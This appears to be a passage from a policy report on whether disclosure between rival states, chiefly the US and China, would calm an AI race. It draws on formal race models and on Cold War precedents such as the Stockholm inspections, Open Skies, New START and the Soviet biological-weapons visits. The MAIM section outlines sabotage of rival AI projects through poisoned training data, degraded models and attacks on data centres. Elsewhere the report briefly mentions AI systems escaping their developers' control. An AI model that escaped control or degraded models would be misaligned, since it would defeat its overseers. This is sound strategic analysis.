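The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. This is one reason to consider promises to share the gains from AI, which would make a rival's success less painful.

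### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and his co-authors compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even that. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
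| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A race is always safest when teams don't know even their own strength. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, but it knows that doing so would make its AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this position, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed.

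The comparison between the last two columns matters more for disclosure between states. When capabilities are private, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls quickly as the range of capability widens. When capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, however strong the two teams are, and close races become rare more slowly. Making capabilities public nearly triples the risk when enmity is at its maximum and the range is 4.

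In one row of the table, with an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, openness instead lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Under secrecy, even the strongest possible team gives up a third of its safety in this case because its rival might be just behind, whereas under openness a leader that can see a gap of at least 0.5 takes every precaution. Armstrong and his co-authors would therefore encourage teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

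### What luck changes

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They let a state with a lower score win by luck, and they measure how little luck counts with a number m, which they call decisiveness. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

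$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}$$

If one of two equal rivals cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20. A rival therefore has little reason to cut safety when m is 1 and a strong temptation to do so when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

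Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that openness may lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or to drop their precautions in order to win if they learn that they are close. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and the safer one below that.

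So the papers disagree because of one assumption, that the best performer is certain to win. Luck matters most to rivals who know they are level, since small changes in effort affect their chances most. When luck matters more, both quickly become more careful. A state that cannot see its rival has less reason to change its behaviour, and a weak one may keep taking risks in a race it would abandon if it knew its rival's progress.

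Nobody knows the value of m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure. They expect it to be high where a new technology is a version of an existing one and low where researchers still have to find an idea that works. By that standard, a race to run known training methods on more chips would be highly decisive, and a race that depended on an undiscovered method would be much less decisive. Governments may also disagree about which kind of race they are in. A government that believes progress is rapid and certain will cut corners on safety even if that belief is wrong.

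Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This describes AI poorly, because a country that comes second may still release dangerous systems along the way. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors include the loser's carelessness as well, both sides invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Precautions that were less than complete when only the winner mattered fall by half if neither state knows either side's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and winner and loser contribute equally to the risk.

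The models also omit things that matter more for disclosure. Their states receive accurate information at no cost, and they learn how capable a rival is, but not how it became so. The states cannot attack each other, and because their capabilities are fixed, they cannot respond by spending more. In practice, governments fear disclosure largely because a rival might copy or destroy what it sees.

### Proof that exposes a state to attack

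In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons when doing so would save both sides money. They calculated that the world's military spending for 2016 could instead have ended world poverty and paid for much else. *The Manhattan Trap* summarizes their explanation and applies it to AI. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring may reveal things that make a state easier to attack.

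Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also see which missiles it does hold. Inspectors checking an AI data centre for a forbidden training run might likewise learn how it is powered and cooled, and which military programs it serves. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to expose cheating and still safe for the inspected state to allow. For many weapons no such level exists, so states put up with an arms race.

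AI falls into the "dead zone" for arms control that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is integrated into armed forces and economies. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

They nevertheless think superintelligence is an exception. Building it would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can already see, so confirming that one exists would reveal little. Superintelligence would not have been built yet, so no hospitals or headquarters would be using it. States could also train frontier models and run military AI at separate sites, so that inspectors could enter one without seeing the other. Katzke and Futerman believe governments would accept some leakage of secrets because avoiding a race would benefit them so much.

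Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a superintelligence project looking different from ordinary business, and it may not. A satellite can show a vast data centre under construction, but not whether its chips will answer customers' questions or train a superintelligence. The companies that build the largest sites want to do both. Katzke and Futerman accept that their case becomes harder to make if developers can spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduce the scale required. Their argument is much stronger on detecting that a rival has the means to start such a project than on confirming that it has not started one.

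### Does each side only want to race if the other does?

How much certainty a state needs about a rival's restraint depends on what it would do if it were certain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so a state with proof that its rival was holding back would still race to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other is racing.

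They illustrate this with a set of payoffs. If both states cooperate, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose a state believes with probability q that its rival will cooperate. It does at least as well by cooperating when

$$10q \ge 2q + 1(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{9}$$

An 11 per cent chance that the rival is holding back would be enough to make holding back the better choice. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth 12, more than mutual cooperation, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of evidence that the rival is holding back would make it better to do the same.

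Katzke and Futerman argue that racing alone is worth little because a lone racer has to get past three dangers. Its rivals may attack before it finishes, it may lose control of what it builds, and whoever controls the system at home may use it to overthrow the country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman add that anyone who expects superintelligence to overwhelm every army should expect these dangers to be severe. This is a good answer to people who think victory would bring safety, but a government confident that it could control its AI and escape attack could still reject it.

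In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and thinks that would be just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, evidence that lowered the second figure below 10 per cent would persuade it to stop. Disclosure could be very useful to such a government, even if it learned nothing new about what China intended to do after winning.

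Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, do not assume that either game is the right one. In their model two countries choose at the same moment between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both later pay a shared cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of coming first anyway. By accelerating against a cautious rival, a country therefore gains

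$$r = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

If r is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where it can be stable for both to be cautious or for both to accelerate, but both would be better off being cautious.

Their payoffs also imply that a country should keep to the normal pace if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing the same is at least r/c. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain r is 16. If the shared cost c is 25, a country needs to be at least 64 per cent sure of its rival. If c is 100, it needs to be only 16 per cent sure. If c is 10, even certainty is not enough. Verification is therefore most useful when the shared cost is intermediate, because the countries already want to cooperate but have serious doubts about each other.

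The RAND study also models countries choosing again in each round until AGI arrives. They can then stay cautious even if they are tempted to rush, because each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does so once. But the threat works only if someone notices the cheating. The chance of AGI arriving in any given round must also be fairly small, since otherwise a country that cheats may win before the other can respond.

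Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the benefits and the dangers, and they leave private information for later work. Their model can therefore show why a country would want to know its rival's pace, but not how it would react to a surprise. A test that revealed a dangerous failure might persuade both governments that c was higher than they had thought. A demonstration of an extraordinary weapon might instead convince them that coming first was worth more, and turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

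### Visibility in the service of sabotage

This report has so far discussed transparency as a way to reassure a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, instead proposes that states see each other's AI projects so that they can threaten the dangerous ones. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper argues that no state will tolerate a rival's bid for a monopoly of power, since the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it. The threatened state would disable the project first, and because each side would expect this, neither would make the attempt.

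The attacks could become more severe over time. Spies would begin by reading a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers might then spoil the training data or quietly degrade the model. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider bombing probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its data centres by building them underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

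In this scheme, a government that can threaten sabotage can press its rival to accept inspections. Inspections let it tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs a chatbot, which protects ordinary services from a blanket attack. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied.

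Coe and Vaynman treat a state's exposure to attack as a harmful side effect of proving that it complies. In their case for MAIM, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this exposure keeps the peace, so states should preserve it. They note that the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither could protect itself from retaliation, and propose similar understandings against fortifying data centres.

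In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were unconvinced by the proposal. Michael Mazarr repeats their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack, and that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it. He expects that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

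Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Neither superpower had a reason to strike first then, because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, rival states would instead promise to strike first.

The objection about military means is most convincing against air and missile attack, and weaker against hacking, on which Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly rely. But covert sabotage has a different weakness. They point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. For the same reason, a developer whose model failed through bad luck might suspect a foreign attack, and sabotage that went unnoticed would deter nobody.

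AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state may miss a rival's real advance until it is too late, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Some invented numbers show how common the second error could be. Suppose that a rival makes a bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of these bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years. About two alarms in three will then be false. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 per cent, more than four alarms in five will be real. This reduction in false alarms is the best argument for transparency under MAIM, but it assumes that states will open their most sensitive sites to the country that is threatening to sabotage them.

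Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. They would combine this promise with good intelligence, enough continued investment that neither falls far behind, and above all resilience. Each would disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and prepare its society to keep working through an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict, and draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

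Mazarr's confidence in this depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one side complete dominance. He may be right, but Hendrycks and his co-authors designed MAIM for a sudden leap, and Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who expected one might act in destabilising ways even if it never came.

### When does disclosure calm?

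The size of the lead matters a great deal, though not always as the race models suggest. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Secrecy hid how far behind Germany was, and disclosure might have slowed the race. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors also note Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the people in charge had other reasons to continue.

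The missile race of the 1950s is a similar case. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America hurried to build more missiles of its own. By 1961 Washington knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. This is doubtful, because America went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, after learning that it was ahead.

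When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States reacted as the models predict for a small gap. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he now pushed it forward, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. However, neither this race nor the missile race tests the models very well, because the main response in both was to spend more money and effort, while in the models states can only trade safety for speed.

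A narrower gap between rivals can make a race more or less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Robert Trager model whether a leader could get a laggard to hold back in exchange for other discoveries. They find that this can prevent a race for a very valuable prize only if the gap falls within a certain range.

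A rival that sees it is too far behind to win may stop racing, but it may also attack. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that an adversary that understood superintelligence and could see the leader's progress would refrain from preventive action only if it thought it might still win, which requires a dangerously close race. Showing a rival a lead of six or seven months might therefore encourage it to hurry, while showing it a lead of several years might frighten it into sabotage. The leader would need to offer some evidence of restraint when it reveals its lead.

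The effect also depends on the type of information. Technical details help a rival catch up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. News of a rival's exact position may slow the race or speed it up, depending on the gap. Evidence that a state is keeping to an agreed pace is more reliably helpful, at least where both sides prefer joint caution, because it shows the rival what it most needs to know without revealing who is ahead. Evidence of shared danger, such as an AI system that escaped its developers' control, gives both sides a reason to slow down, though it may also reveal that the system was impressive.

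When it is safe to share information about capabilities depends on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when they would have a bomb. The work was secret by then, and the United States was spending money on speed at the expense of safety. In the model, openness about capabilities is safer early on because nobody yet knows what effort will achieve. Near the end of a race, the same openness can make rivals speed up. States that want to exchange information throughout would do well to agree early on what they will later stop showing, and to keep checking compliance after they stop comparing capabilities.

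Finally, the effect of transparency depends on what a rival can do with what it sees. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals could not react to an advance they did not know about, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors credit the secrecy with avoiding a regional race. Few of the largest AI projects could stay hidden this way. A state that cannot hide its data centres could still build the resilience that Mazarr recommends. If the data centres were harder to destroy, the state would risk less by telling a rival where they are. However, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to avoid such fortification, and they warn that even a rumour of it could lead a rival to suspect a bid for dominance.

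## What did disclosure between rival states achieve before AI?

Since 1975, rival states have given each other notice of army exercises, flown cameras over each other's bases, counted each other's nuclear missiles and filled in forms about their biological research. Some of these measures worked well for decades. But in biology, the field most like AI, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for about 16 years while party to a treaty that banned it. It took a defector to convince Western leaders that the programme existed.

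### Exercises that might hide an invasion

During the Cold War, governments in Eastern and Western Europe worried that an enemy might start an invasion under cover of a training exercise. In 1975 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Helsinki Final Act*, in which they promised each other 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops.

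The promise was voluntary. Governments could choose whether to invite observers, and nobody had a right to inspect anything. For the Soviet Union, the promise covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European neighbours. An American paper of the time, now in the Ford Library, called the measures "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them.

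Relations soon worsened as the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan, Poland declared martial law, and the two blocs quarrelled over new missiles in Europe. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, reports that between 1975 and 1986 governments announced 72 large exercises and let observers watch 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. They also announced 53 smaller exercises and let observers watch 19. They failed to strengthen the measures at follow-up conferences in Belgrade and Madrid.

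A new round of talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The talks sped up only when Mikhail Gorbachev began to change Soviet policy. Moscow accepted on-site inspection only in the late summer of 1986, a few weeks after letting American scientists set up seismometers near its nuclear test site. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) was much stricter than the Helsinki text.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
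|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | If the host wishes | Host must invite every participant, from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |

Each state also had to send the others a calendar of the coming year's exercises by 15 November. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it, and it had to give notice of any exercise with more than 75,000 troops a year before that calendar was due.

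The main novelty was the right of inspection. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could name an area and demand to see it. It had to give reasons, but the other side could not delay the visit by disputing them. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36. The inspectors then had 48 hours to look around, on the ground or from the air, with their own cameras and binoculars. Their government sent a report to all the participants. The host could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites, but could not declare whole training areas off limits to avoid an inspection.

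These rules avoid a problem with costly signals, which is that an aggressive state may be willing to give up more than a peaceful one to calm its rival. Giving six weeks' notice does little harm to a defensive army, but an army planning a surprise attack would lose the surprise. If it massed its forces without notice, the breach would be a warning. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article of the time in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged that the agreement reduced the "remote but still significant risks of surprise attack". The rules left a gap, because a state could call a snap exercise of up to 40,000 troops and announce it only as they set off.

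NATO had wanted lower thresholds, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, it gave way in the last days of negotiations because its military advisers did not think the difference mattered much. Observers at the first exercises under the new rules, in 1987, found that states were complying. The participants turned the Stockholm rules into the Vienna Document in 1990 and last issued a new version in 2011. The rules lasted longer than the conditions that had made them useful. According to Richter's OSCE article, after fighting began in Ukraine in 2014, the number and size of exercises and flights near borders rose to levels that Europe had not seen since the Cold War.

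### Cameras over each other's territory

The Open Skies Treaty let states look at each other's forces directly. Members could send unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, and the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* notes that a host could not put any area off limits. Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year. NATO countries and members of the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in March 1992, and it came into force ten years later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) reports that the treaty's 34 members had carried out 1,500 flights by October 2019.

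The Open Skies flights gave most members pictures they could not otherwise get, because they had no satellites of their own, as the Congressional Research Service points out. When the United States signed the treaty, most analysts expected the flights to reveal little that satellites could not, but the great powers came to use them for pictures they could share. *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), explains that governments usually keep satellite images to themselves to hide how good their satellites are, whereas Open Skies pictures could be shown to anyone. Even a mediocre picture that everyone can examine can therefore be more useful in settling an argument between governments than an excellent one kept secret. Members flew over Russia 22 times in the first phase of the war in Ukraine.

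The treaty broke down over access. Russia restricted some flights, and the United States responded by limiting the length of flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases that Russian crews had used. The United States also accused Russia of using the pictures to plan possible strikes on critical infrastructure. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, in which the monitoring that reassures a rival also helps it choose targets.

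The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. America's allies could still photograph Russia from the air and might pass the pictures to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over America. Russia's foreign minister had already demanded written assurances that the allies would not share the pictures, Daily Sabah (2020) reported. The Biden administration declined to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*), about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, attributes Russia's exit partly to fear that the pictures would be shared and partly to political motives. The remaining 32 members could still fly over each other, but few of them had much to fear from the rest.

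### Counting missiles

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined disclosure with limits. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads and 700 long-range missiles and bombers. To let the other check compliance, each side reported what it had twice a year, gave notice of missile launches and accepted up to 18 inspections a year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). They also exchanged telemetry, the data a missile sends back during a test flight.

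The exchange gave each side an up-to-date account of the other's arsenal, which it could compare with what its satellites and inspectors saw. Both governments announced that they had met the limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). By then Russia had held Crimea for almost four years and relations were poor, but each side evidently still valued knowing the other's numbers.

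The exchange of information under New START stopped three years before the treaty ended. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how President Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In early 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and he wanted Britain and France included in future talks. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States took similar steps in return. A government can stop sending data on the day it decides to, whereas building or dismantling a missile force takes years.

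New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept. Trump said he preferred a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and his officials wanted China in the talks. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found that, for the first time in decades, there were no binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals, and no active negotiations to restore them. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), gave a slightly more hopeful account, citing reports that Washington and Moscow had agreed to keep talking about a successor. That agreement would not in itself restore the data and inspections that both sides have lost.

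### Biological declarations that few people read

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports instead, and they expanded these in 1991. The reports include details of each government's biodefence research, its vaccine plants and any weapons programme it has had since 1946.

Participation was low at first but has improved. The convention's support office said that 113 states submitted reports in 2024, the most ever (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) puts the membership at 189, so about 40 per cent did not report that year. Thirty-five states had never submitted a report, down from 62 in 2020.

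Even a complete set of reports would be of little use if nobody studied them. About 65 per cent of those that arrived in the first part of 2025 were open only to other governments, so journalists and independent scientists could not check them. Governments make little use of their access. When the support office polled around 60 officials who deal with the convention in their own countries, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 30 per cent said they hardly ever did and 29 per cent said they never did. These officials were attending a workshop on the subject, so officials in general may well read the reports less often. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also point to a lack of analysis and to doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The office itself warned members that the reports were not designed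 to show whether a state was complying.

### A weapons programme in a civilian institute

In 1973, a year after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed and produced biological weapons. Western governments grew suspicious when anthrax spores escaped from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they organised no joint response. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a former research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) describes what happened next. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, was the only person who took part in all the visits that followed.

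George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account, and he invited British and American experts to see for themselves. Negotiators first had to settle how long the visits would last, what the visitors could record and which vaccinations they needed. The negotiations took long enough for the institutes to clean up and prepare cover stories.

The experts toured four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk the staff kept them out of the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine rules. At Koltsovo technicians admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials promptly contradicted them. In Leningrad, where Pasechnik had worked, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt and their explosive test chambers for agricultural projects. A Soviet team visited four American sites in December. It found old bunkers and derelict equipment from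 a programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that America had kept a weapons capability in reserve.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin's government admitted the violation. The admission appeared in Russia's return under the convention, according to notes of a 1992 conversation in the Meselson Archive (2025). The notes also record a Russian view that the political leadership had finally prevailed over "some more narrow interests". The government could use the annual form to report the programme truthfully once it wanted to.

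In September 1992 the three governments agreed on further visits. Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time, and working groups would look at how to visit military ones. In the joint statement, which FAS reproduces, Russia claimed that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30 per cent.

British and American teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk for a second time. At the other three, according to Kelly, they found signs of work since 1975 that the stated purpose did not explain, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. The two sides could not agree on what counted as a site. Some of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and Russia would open the neighbouring buildings only if the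 visitors gave up one of their four visits.

Russia's return visits alarmed the whole American drug industry, which no one had intended. In February 1994 Russian experts went to two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, one of them a long-derelict site that had been an American weapons factory in the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company. A British firm, Evans Medical, managed a similar visit comfortably with help from government advisers.

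By the end of 1994 the visits had stopped. The military laboratories were still closed to visitors, Russia's account of its past work fell well short of what the others expected, and new rules limited each visit to two days. Russia had also received little in return. The nuclear powers had offered civilian technology to states that gave up the bomb, but the co-operation promised to Russia on converting weapons plants never took place. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart, who did not reply.

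The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew, encouraged Yeltsin's admission and led to the dismantling of some equipment. But they never produced conclusive proof, and they left Russia's military programme concealed. Kelly's team depended on defectors and satellite images to judge what their hosts told them. Kelly found that partial access could make matters worse, because visitors naturally assumed that a locked room contained something incriminating. If Russia had in fact stopped the programme, its own restrictions on access prevented it from showing this.

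The dispute also damaged the convention. Its members had spent six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Kelly lists the drug industry's anger over the Russian visits among the causes. The members are still looking for a substitute. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates working through a draft report by consensus in August 2026. It also notes that Iran and Russia objected in recent sessions and that the last session is due on 7 to 11 December.

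### Did disclosure produce the trust?

Richter inclines to the view that rivals disclose things once they have decided to get along. He points out that before the Helsinki conference, West Germany had made agreements with Moscow and its allies, and the superpowers had signed an arms treaty. The Helsinki measures stagnated when relations worsened, and the states agreed on inspections within months when relations improved under Gorbachev. He concludes that states could strengthen the measures only once there was a general understanding about détente. The ends of the later treaties also fit this view. Putin's main condition for resuming New START was about Ukraine, not missiles.

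The same history also gives some support to the opposite view. Richter himself says that the 1987 visits helped the two sides' officers to trust each other, because they met as professionals for the first time and saw that the rules were being kept. The Warsaw Pact announced a more defensive doctrine in May of that year, and the superpowers agreed in December to give up their intermediate-range missiles. This order of events is consistent with disclosure having helped, but also with Gorbachev's reforms having caused the visits, the new doctrine and the missile agreement. The inspections may still have contributed, because by accepting them Gorbachev gave Western governments evidence of his intentions that speeches could not supply.

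The biological visits are hard to fit into either account. Relations between Moscow and the West were warmer in 1992 than they had been for decades, yet the Russian military would not open its laboratories. The visits did not create trust either, because they left the British and Americans more certain that Russia was hiding something, which it probably was. Institutions that hold secrets may stay closed even when relations between leaders improve, and disclosure reassures a rival only if the rival is not alarmed by what it learns.

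Historians cannot rerun the 1980s without the inspections, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled. The first view better explains when states accept intrusive checks, but it goes too far if it implies that disclosure between enemies is worthless. States announced military exercises throughout the worst years of the early 1980s, made observation flights over Russia while it was fighting in Ukraine, and counted each other's warheads for years after Russia seized Crimea. This required only that each side still wanted the information and had something to offer for it. By that standard, the United States and China could begin with modest notifications while relations are bad, but would probably need a political change before either admitted inspectors to its most sensitive laboratories.

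### How AI compares

The older arrangements worked best for things that a state could not easily copy, hide or change.

| What a state discloses | Can an outsider count it? | How quickly can it change? | Who usually holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army exercises | Yes, from the ground or air | Weeks | Armed forces |
| Nuclear missiles | Yes, with inspections | Years | Armed forces |
| Biological agents | No, since a sample can grow into a stockpile | Days or weeks | Governments, universities and companies |
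| AI chips | Mostly, if they are in large data centres | Months or years | Mostly companies |
| Model weights and algorithms | No, since anyone who has them can copy them | Hours | Mostly companies |

AI chips are a little like missiles, because they are physical objects, a state needs a great many of them, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Model weights are more like a culture of anthrax, because an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell how many others exist. An agreement that counted only chips would leave out the weights, which matter most once training is over.

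The purpose of equipment is also as ambiguous in AI as it was in biology. An inspector who sees 300 tanks knows they are weapons, but the visitors in Leningrad had to argue about whether equipment was for processing salt. The operator of a data centre that also trained military models would not need a cover story, because its civilian work would be real.

Commercial secrecy is likely to cause more trouble for AI than it did for biology. In the 1990s Russia opened state-owned sites, and the private companies that objected were American. The leading AI developers in both the United States and China are companies with competitors. They would have Pfizer's reasons for resisting foreign visitors and probably stronger ones. A drug company can protect a product with patents, while an AI developer depends mainly on keeping its methods secret. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have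 had some success with a compromise. *The OPCW at five* (Mathews, 2002) describes analytical instruments with "blinded" software that shows only whether a chemical relevant to weapons is present. Nobody can yet do this as simply for an AI model, because inspectors have no agreed list of what to look for.

AI also moves too fast for periodic reports. A state's annual report under the Biological Weapons Convention is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so the events in it are between three and a half and fifteen and a half months old. The average gap between American and Chinese frontier models has been about seven months. By the time a rival read such a report on AI, its own models might have overtaken those described. Even New START's six-monthly exchanges would be too slow. The closest precedents for AI are the notifications that states sent just before an event, such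 as a missile launch or a large exercise. For these to work, both sides would have to agree in advance which events in AI require notice.

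## What could AI powers show each other, and what would it cost them?

The United States and China can already learn a good deal about each other's AI without any agreement. American developers publish system cards for their new models. Chinese companies have to register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration, which publishes lists of registered services. Satellite images show data centres under construction, and analysts estimate their size from the cooling equipment. Many Chinese developers also release their model weights, so American engineers can examine the models on their own computers.

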